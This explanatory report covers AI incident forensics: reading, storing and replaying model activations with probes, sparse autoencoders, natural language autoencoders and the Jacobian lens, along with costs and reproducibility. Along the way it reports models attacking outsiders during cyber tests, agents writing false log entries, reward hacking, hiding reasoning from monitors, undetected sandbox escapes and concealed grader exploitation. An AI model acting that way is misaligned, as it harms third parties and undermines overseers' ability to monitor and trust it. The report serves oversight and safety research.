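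In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran models in it, read their reasoning and questioned them about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it replied that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its environment is not real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, examines the nine Mythos 5 runs that affected outsiders, one of them in depth.

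### How far written reasoning can be relied on

In both incidents with Mythos 5, the transcript contained misleading reasoning. Investigators also have to consider reasoning that a model never writes down, and recent models can do much more of it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the new model was better at avoiding monitoring.

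UK AISI has measured the change in the monitorability of models it tests before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

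One study tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

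A further test covered actions instead of reasoning. Models were asked to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but it still refused the task in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

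Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI trace the decline to ordinary improvements in models. Getting better at predicting text lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and so do certain design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Developers want most of these changes for other reasons, so they are unlikely to give them up. The researchers name activations as another possible basis for monitoring.

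If an agent writes that it is about to do something forbidden and then does it, its written reasoning is still strong evidence. But these findings make the absence of such a statement weaker evidence that the agent had no plan. AISI's tests measure what models can do rather than what they usually do, and a model that solves a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan a crime that way. Even so, a court now has less reason to assume that an elaborate plan would leave traces in the chain of thought.

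### Whether better transcripts would be enough

Many of the problems in these investigations have simpler remedies than recording internal states. The false entries that METR found were already false when they were recorded, so safe storage alone would not have prevented them. OpenAI would also have had to keep the agents from reaching the systems that carry out and record their actions. Existing tamper-evident techniques can reveal later changes to a stored log. Better logging could also have supplied the missing times and activity. Investigators can also search text on a very large scale. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

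Working monitors might have prevented the harm. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the ExploitGym tests, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it had already released, would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that, after its own incident, the institute tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Taylor, writing in May in a personal capacity, judged that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, because a monitor reads their reasoning or they admit it.

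This is a convincing answer to the Hugging Face case, where the agents wrote down what they were doing and the investigators lacked a complete and trustworthy record. It works less well for Mythos 5. Anthropic had the transcript, with no sign of tampering, and still misjudged the incident in July. One of its newer monitors, which reads the chain of thought after a run, would have missed the incident too, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The company corrected its mistake mainly by experimenting on the model. So a developer that wants its incidents properly investigated has to keep a working copy of the exact model as well as the text, and let investigators use that copy. They may then be able to recover activations by replay, even if nobody saved them at the time.

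Such experiments would also help the lawyer in the Tylenol case, up to a point. An expert could re-run the conversation with 500 mg in place of 8,000 mg and see whether the advice changed. If the chatbot recommended a six-hour wait at every dose, the company could not claim that the chatbot's reply had taken the overdose into account. But the re-runs would not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the doses or had distinguished them and given the same answer anyway. Asking the model whether 8,000 mg is dangerous would test its medical knowledge, but an expert could find out whether it used that knowledge in this conversation only by examining its activations.

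## How internal states are turned into readable entries

An expert would need a tool to turn the activations from the Tylenol conversation into something a court could read. Researchers have four main ways of doing this. The entries below are invented, and all describe the same activation, from the last token before the chatbot's reply.

| Tool | Entry | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Dangerous dose": 0.91 | A question that the developer chose in advance |
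| Sparse autoencoder | Feature 20417, "medicine quantities": 3.1; feature 882, "risk of harm": 1.4 | A dictionary learned from data, with labels added afterwards |
| Natural language autoencoder | "Question about a painkiller dose well above the daily limit; a warning is likely next" | Ordinary English |
| Jacobian lens | dose, liver, danger, hours | Single tokens in the model's own vocabulary |

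### Probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $h$ and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. For a toy activation of three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) and $b = -1$, the weighted sum plus $b$ is 1.08 and the score is 0.75. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

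To train a probe for dangerous doses, engineers would write many messages that mention safe or dangerous doses, run the model on each, and save the activation at one layer. They would label the dangerous examples $y = 1$ and the safe ones $y = 0$. A computer would then adjust $w$ and $b$ to make this loss, averaged over the examples, as small as possible:

$$-\big[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

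The loss is small when dangerous examples score near 1 and safe ones near 0. Training doesn't change the language model itself. After training, a score of 0.75 means, at best, a 75% chance that the message belongs with the dangerous examples. It does not mean a 75% chance that the model recognised an overdose, because the engineers could label the messages but not what the model recognised.

Engineers can also get $w$ more simply, by subtracting the average activation without the property from the average with it, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies this method to reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, found a direction using simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet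 passages that scored highest along it. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These passages share little with the code examples except the idea of gaming a test, so they are good evidence that the direction tracks that idea.

Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its probes caught cases missed by language models that monitored the chain of thought, and they also worked well outside their training data. But Goodfire's examples of reward hacking range from copying a memorised solution, despite instructions not to, to reasoning about hidden tests. Only the copying is plainly cheating, so anyone who finds "reward hacking: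 0.9" in a log needs to know how Goodfire labelled its examples.

### From token scores to a score for the run

A probe produces a score for every token, and an agent's run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 0.95 and the rest score 0.02. The average is 0.03, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 0.95.

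Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several rules on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One rule keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

$$E_j = \tfrac{1}{2} r_j + \tfrac{1}{2} E_{j-1}$$

Here $r_j$ is the weighted sum for token $j$, and the score for the run is the highest value that $E_j$ reaches. A linear probe that used plain averaging missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. Switching to the running average cut that to under 2%, but raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from 0.5% to about 14%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest. A log entry such as "cyberattack: 0.4" is therefore hard to interpret without the rule that produced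 the number.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI describe a probe that reads one layer of the company's model Beam. For each token, the probe compresses an activation of 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses those 64 to update a running state of 128 numbers. Each score can therefore reflect earlier messages as well as the current token.

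The training set contained 52,387 conversations, about half from real deployments and the rest from automated attacks and outside vendors. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed set of policy questions to label each chunk harmful or harmless, leaving a chunk unlabelled if the label depended on a question whose answer was uncertain. This produced about a million labelled chunks.

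Alfano and colleagues set the probe's thresholds so it would flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the specialized probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text. In one simulated conversation, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine "sanitization". The probe flagged the request, the model's reasoning and the command that overwrote the data, while Kimi K3 flagged none of them.

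An investigator needs to know where in a run the score rose, because the probe flags harmful requests as well as harmful help. A high score during the user's message is evidence about the user, and the model may still refuse. Training affects how well a probe can make this distinction. Alfano and colleagues trained the same network on chunk labels and on one label per conversation, and scored both versions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version trained on conversation labels was slightly better at recognising which conversations contained harm (0.96 against 0.95), but far worse at finding the harmful requests within them (0.65 against 0.90).

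Even with chunk labels, the time of the first alert shows only roughly when the harm began. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, 1,586 had their first alert in the first harmful chunk, 795 had it later and 279 had it earlier. The other 168 produced no alert.

A probe's score is compact, and a developer can measure the probe's error rate on labelled examples. The score's great weakness as a record is that it covers only one question. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to one version of a model. An entry therefore has to identify both the probe's version and the model's.

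### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a question in advance, because it learns its dictionary of features from data. In a standard version, the encoder computes the strength of every feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{e} h + b_{e})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, but most of its entries should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each in proportion to its strength:

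$$\hat{h} = b_{d} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the following loss over a very large number of activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the lists shorter. Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Training requires so much data that Goodfire built software able to collect 3 billion activations from the model Kimi K2 Thinking overnight.

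At this point the features are identified only by number. To label feature 882, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it was most active and writes down what they seem to have in common. The label "risk of harm" is therefore a hypothesis about the feature, and another analyst might have called it "medical warnings". A careful log would store the feature's number and strength, and keep the label separately so that people could correct it.

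Features can reveal competing pieces of information that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An "ends in 91" feature was active before the tool call, and an "ends in 92" feature was active at the tool's result. The researchers estimated that the first feature contributed more to the final answer. The model seems to have already worked out the answer itself and reported that instead of the tool's result.

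But a concept can be missing from the dictionary. In another experiment, the same team investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the software that grades a model's answers, and to hide doing so. An autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting the grader, the goal that explained them all. So if "overdose" did not appear in a list of features from the Tylenol conversation, the autoencoder might have had no feature for it. The list also leaves out whatever part of the activation the decoder failed to rebuild, so nobody can recover the exact activation from it.

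When the question is known in advance, a probe may be the better choice. Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, discusses cases in which classifiers using raw activations detected hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data better than sparse features did.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also rebuilds activations, but from an English description. The verbalizer, the copy of the model that writes the description, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a token would normally go, and produces a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, the copy that rebuilds the activation, stops at the layer that the activation came from. If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

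$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $z$ is a description that the verbalizer wrote for $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and earns a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to predict the original numbers. Both parts first practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense.

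The researchers measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. This share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so even the finished descriptions leave out 20 to 40% of the variation. The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

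#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". The researchers found the same pattern in four other transcripts, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. This is the most convincing result of the audit, because the researchers could confirm it from the training data without relying on the NLA. It would also have been hard to find with a probe, since nobody would have thought to train one to detect the idea that a user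 writing in English is really Russian.

In the rigged-calculator test, some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. A single summary of the whole run would have lost that distinction.

They also looked for signs that the model recognised tests as tests without writing so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

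In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, however, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens rarely included the short passage where the model wrote that it was being tested. A log made from sampled tokens can therefore miss something written in plain English in the transcript. The choice of layer also matters. In the experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned exploiting the grader, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

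Because an NLA description is written in sentences, it can distinguish "the dose is too high" from "the user worries that the dose is too high", which no list of features can do directly. But its details are sometimes false, and nobody can trace a phrase back to a particular part of the activation. The verbalizer's wording is also partly random, so it may describe the same activation differently the next time. An opposing expert checking an entry would need the activation itself and would probably want many descriptions of it.

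### The J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic published a tool that produces words without using a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is based on how activations affect what a model goes on to write. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the model's last layer at that token and every later one. They average the result over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

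$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging $J_\ell$ across prompts removes effects peculiar to any one prompt. The T-lens from the Mythos 5 investigation uses the similarity between activations instead of their effects.

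The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding together a small number of these word directions. The limit on that number is partly the researchers' choice. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space to a neuroscience theory in which the brain shares a few pieces of information widely and processes most of the rest unconsciously. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the same comparison for general readers. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

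The J-lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly as it counted. In safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the model was in a staged scenario. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

These words have no grammar, which limits their value as evidence. "Fake" might mean that the model took the scenario to be fake, that it was reading about a fake document, or that it was about to fake something. The basic lens covers only single tokens, so "overdose" cannot appear in the list if the model's vocabulary splits it into two, although the researchers have extensions for longer expressions. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the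 next word of the output, so an entry needs to specify the layer. Most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

#### A request for a log feed

A week after the J-space paper appeared, the security company Mitiga published *The Logs We've Never Had* (2026), which urges Anthropic and every other leading developer to give business customers J-space data about the agents they run. Mitiga would accept raw word lists, signals derived from them or finished alerts, as long as the format was documented. A customer could then raise an alarm if "injection" appeared in the data while an agent was reading a web page, or if "manipulation" appeared while it was changing a file. After an incident, the customer could ask whether the agent knew that some data was false or had been deceived by it.

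Mitiga compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006 but did not offer a log of customers' account activity until November 2013. Mitiga sells security monitoring and would benefit from a new source of data, but it acknowledges the limits. It expects false alarms, such as when an agent reads a report about phishing and shows "blackmail" only because it understood the report. It also expects developers to object to the cost, the exposure of trade secrets and the risk that attackers will study the feed to avoid detection. Techstrong TV's *Mitiga Sees J-Space as New AI Agent Telemetry* adds that such a system would need common frameworks, scalable storage and cooperation between developers and security companies.

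Ten weeks later there was still no feed, according to Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On*. Anthropic has released the basic method, so a company that runs an open model on its own servers can produce the readings itself. Customers of closed models cannot, because they have no access to the activations. A feed would give them a copy of the readings outside the developer's control, rather like the data in the wrecked Tesla, although the developer would still have produced it. A feed would help the man in the Tylenol case only if the chatbot's operator was a separate company that received the feed and had to hand it over.

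### Which readouts run on live traffic

The readouts known to run continuously on live systems are mostly probes. Google DeepMind now runs probes on public versions of Gemini to look for attempted cyberattacks, drawing on research by Kramár and colleagues. In the researchers' tests, the best arrangement let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. Anthropic has also deployed probes as a first stage in detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

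OpenAI runs its probes on internal traffic. Outside the AI developers, the Japanese company Rakuten detects personal data token by token to avoid passing private information to other providers. Reflection AI has built its probe into two widely used programs for running language models, but its published results come from benchmarks and recorded conversations. Anthropic has used NLAs and the J-lens for audits and investigations. Running an NLA on everything is impractical because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

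Probes built for the same purpose produce different kinds of record. Alfano and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's probes are trained on one label per conversation turn, and Google's on one label for the whole conversation. Reflection AI's experiment suggests that probes trained on such broad labels may be good at detecting that something harmful happened but poor at locating it.

It is unclear whether any of these companies keep the scores. Software that blocks harmful replies can discard each score after comparing it with the threshold. A company that stored only alerts would have no entry for a run that scored 0.02 or for one that scored just below the threshold. Keeping every score would fix this, but only for what the probes are designed to detect. The live probes described here are designed to detect cyberattacks, jailbreaks, misbehaving agents and personal data, but not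 a dangerous dose of Tylenol.

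## What recording costs, and whether states can be recomputed

A research project can afford to keep every activation, but a large commercial service cannot. It is usually much cheaper to keep the tokens and the model and recompute the activations if somebody needs them. The recomputed numbers differ slightly from the originals, and the method fails if the company has deleted the model or refuses to run it.

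### The size of the record

Take a model with 80 layers, in which each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers and each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes. These dimensions are typical of a model with about 70 billion weights. One activation per layer comes to

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.31 MB for every token. The text itself takes about 4 bytes per token. A billion tokens therefore produce 1.31 petabytes (PB) of activations, against 4 GB of text.

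If the chatbot in the Tylenol case were this large, its 25-token question and 48-token reply would produce about 96 MB. Storing that for six months would cost about a cent. The expense comes from storing every other conversation too, because nobody knows in advance which one will lead to a lawsuit.

Readouts are much smaller. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes each activation with 64 active features from a dictionary of about a million. Each feature takes 20 bits to identify and 8 bits for its strength, or 3.5 bytes in total, so one layer takes 224 bytes per token. Twenty probe scores of two bytes each take 40 bytes.

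Amazon's standard storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes (TB), $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 after that, according to Toor of the storage company Cloudian. Amazon's cheapest archive storage costs about $0.00099 per gigabyte per month. The six-month storage costs below count a gigabyte as a billion bytes.

| Record | Size per billion tokens | Standard storage | Cheapest archive |
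|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 GB | $0.55 | $0.02 |
| 20 probe scores | 40 GB | $5.50 | $0.24 |
| 64 features at one layer | 224 GB | $31 | $1.30 |
| 64 features at every layer | 17.9 TB | $2,500 | $106 |
| One activation at every layer | 1.31 PB | $168,000 | $7,800 |

For the archive, AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a 180-day minimum charge, a retrieval fee and 40 KB of extra billable data per file. The probe scores for the Tylenol conversation would take about 3 KB, so a company would have to bundle many conversations into one file to benefit from the low price.

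Features from every layer take up about as much space as the raw activations from a single layer, which total 16.4 TB. For roughly the same money, a company can keep either a lossy summary of every layer's activations or a complete record of one layer's. The complete record is more useful if experts already know which layer matters, because they can apply new tools to it later.

Researchers have stored activations on this scale. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, saved about 22 PB to train sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports storing about 110 PB of data. But a service that processed a trillion tokens a day on the example model would produce about twelve times the *Gemma Scope 2* total each day.

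### The work of recording

A probe adds almost no computation. Twenty linear probes at one layer need about 330,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the 70-billion-weight model needs about 140 billion (roughly two per weight).

A sparse autoencoder costs far more, because it has to calculate the strength of all million features to find out which 64 are active. For a dictionary of $2^{20}$ features, the encoder needs

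$$2 \times 8{,}192 \times 2^{20} \approx 17 \text{ billion operations}$$

per token at each layer, or about 12% of the work of running the model. Software can skip inactive features in most other steps, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that this encoding step still accounted for much of the computation in training. Encoding all 80 layers would take nearly ten times as much work as producing the reply. The 18 TB record in the table is therefore cheap to store but very expensive to make.

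Raw activations need no extra calculation, but the server has to move them off the chip without delaying the next token. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built software that copies activations into a separate buffer on the chip and sends them out while the model continues working. With models of up to 14 billion weights, capturing activations at every layer slowed a moderately busy service by about 6%. Yu and colleagues also tested a version of an older plug-in, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), that saves selected internal states. With that plug-in, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at only one request per second.

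The new software is also limited by the speed of the connection between the chip and the rest of the server. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 capture points, including large records of attention, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long. Skipping some requests reduced one such slowdown from 692% to 56%, but left the record incomplete.

Capturing a number can change the calculation. Chips save time by merging steps, and a capture point between two steps can prevent the merger and alter the rounding. Yu and colleagues found that copying the residual stream left the model's output identical to the last bit, but copying certain intermediate values inside the attention step changed the output. A company that adds capture points only after an incident should therefore check that they don't change the calculation it is trying to examine.

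*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic, either before each new token or in the background. In a laptop test using a tiny model on an ordinary processor, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. Khatri expects probes to take up a larger share of the time on faster chips but has not measured this.

Khatri also overloaded the system with a deliberately slow background probe. The probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations, but the software counted every loss. For evidence, this count is nearly as important as the scores, because a log without it might show no alarm only because the probe skipped the relevant token. When Khatri made the model wait for the probe, nothing was lost, but the speed fell by 53%. The software logs only the shape and number format of each activation, so nobody could use the logs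 to apply a different probe later.

### Replay

An activation at one token depends on that token, the earlier ones, the model's weights and the way the company runs the model:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_t;\ \theta,\ c)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens, $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the configuration. The software may pick each new token partly at random, but once the log contains that token, recomputing the activations doesn't require repeating the random choice. An expert can feed the whole conversation, including the reply, into the model in one pass and obtain the activations at every token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single pass often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them one by one.

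For this to work, the company has to keep:

- the exact tokens, since the same text can sometimes be split in more than one way
- inputs that the user never saw, such as the company's instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and results from tools
- the exact weights, including any later fine-tuning and any rounding that made the model cheaper to run
- the software version, number format, type of chip and any deliberate changes to activations during the run

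If future systems store their memories as lists of numbers, the company will have to keep those lists as well.

Replay costs less than storage. The example model needs about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations to process a billion tokens. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, replaying all the tokens would take 97 hours of chip time and cost about $290. The chip speed and rental price are assumptions, but even at $10 an hour the total would be less than $1,000, compared with $7,800 for six months in the cheapest archive. Replaying the Tylenol conversation alone would take a fraction of a second once the weights were loaded.

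Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether to store or recompute. *CacheGen* (2023) compared the two for the cached values of an 8,500-token text in a 13-billion-weight model. Storage cost about $0.05 a month, while each recomputation could cost as little as $0.00085. The *Llama Scope* project (2024) regenerated its activations because storing them would have taken about 4,000 times as much space as the text. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Their estimate is based on Google's own equipment and does not hold for the example model at Amazon's prices. They also knew they would use the data repeatedly, whereas almost nobody would ever look at the activations from an ordinary conversation.

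### Why a replay differs slightly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

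A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in groups that depend partly on how much work it has. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, so the grouping can depend on how many other people are using the service. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably.

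These differences are tiny, but they can change the text. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one candidate token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5. Another token overtook it, and the rest of the answer changed. The model was processing only one request, and the variation came from the attention software, so batch size is not the only cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

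Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations, so that each request's sums happen in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs of a small model then gave identical outputs, with a speed penalty of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the use of this approach in SGLang, a program for running language models.

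Later methods add less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary, and obtains repeatable results through scheduling instead. Qi and colleagues fix the layout of the batch around the requests that need protection. One version of their method added 0.5 to 0.8% to response times, but it guarantees the same result only on the same hardware and software, with the same batch size. A company using it for evidence would have to log those details too.

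Replay avoids the worst of the problem even without these methods. The expert supplies the recorded tokens instead of letting the model choose them, so a small difference at one token cannot change the tokens that follow. Karvonen and colleagues compared the tokens in recorded answers with those a second system would have picked at the same points using the same random numbers, and more than 98% matched.

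An exact match is much harder to achieve. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing replay directly. The researchers had a model generate a response, fed the prompt and response back into a separate copy of the system, and compared the scores for the next token. With the default settings of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, only 53 of 384 comparisons matched to the last bit for Llama-3.1-8B, and only 5 for Gemma3-4B. A batch-invariant mode raised this to all 384 for Llama, but the count for Gemma either stayed at 5 or rose only to 192, depending on the attention software. The researchers' own system matched every time for both models.

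These counts do not measure how large the differences were, which matters more for a readout. If rounding changes an activation by $\delta$, it changes the weighted sum in a linear probe by $w \cdot \delta$. A change of 0.02 in that sum would move a score of 0.91 by less than 0.002, which would matter only if the score were very close to a threshold. A sparse autoencoder may be less stable, because a weak feature can appear in one replay but not the next. An expert can measure the effect by replaying the conversation many times with different batch sizes and reporting the range of scores.

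Mixture-of-experts models could cause larger differences. These models send each token through only some of their parts, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that the choice of parts can depend on other requests in the batch. A replay might then use a part that the original run did not. A company could reduce this risk by recording which parts processed each token.

### Keeping the model

Storage costs give a company little reason to delete old weights. The example model's 140 GB of weights would cost about $3 a month to keep in standard storage. Maintaining compatible software and chips and protecting the weights from theft takes more work.

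In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. This is the clearest commitment of its kind, but it is voluntary and doesn't give outside investigators access. Preserving a released model also doesn't necessarily preserve every configuration in which customers used it. It is unclear whether other leading developers have made similar promises. For models with downloadable weights, anyone can keep a copy, so an expert may be able to replay a conversation without the developer's help.

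Investigators may be unable to access a model even when its weights survive. This happened to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had encrypted the model they needed. An encrypted model, unlike a deleted one, might still be replayed later under controlled conditions. If an expert does get to run a model, the opposing side may still demand proof that it was the right one.

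### What to capture, and when

A company has four basic options. The table shows the cost of each for a billion tokens over six months in standard storage, assuming that sampling and triggered capture each save the activations for 1% of tokens.

| Design | What the company keeps | Cost | In the Tylenol case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture everything | 1.31 PB of activations | $168,000 | The original activations |
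| Sample at random | 13.1 TB of activations | $1,800 | A 1% chance of the original activations |
| Capture on a trigger | 13.1 TB of activations | $1,800 | The original activations, if something set off the trigger |
| Replay on demand | 4 GB of text and 140 GB of weights | $20 | Recomputed activations, if the company can still run the model |

Sampling suits an auditor who wants to know how often something happens. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of runs in the sample, not on their share of all traffic, so a very large service could save far less than 1% of its runs. Sampling is almost useless for investigating a particular accident, because the run involved was probably not saved.

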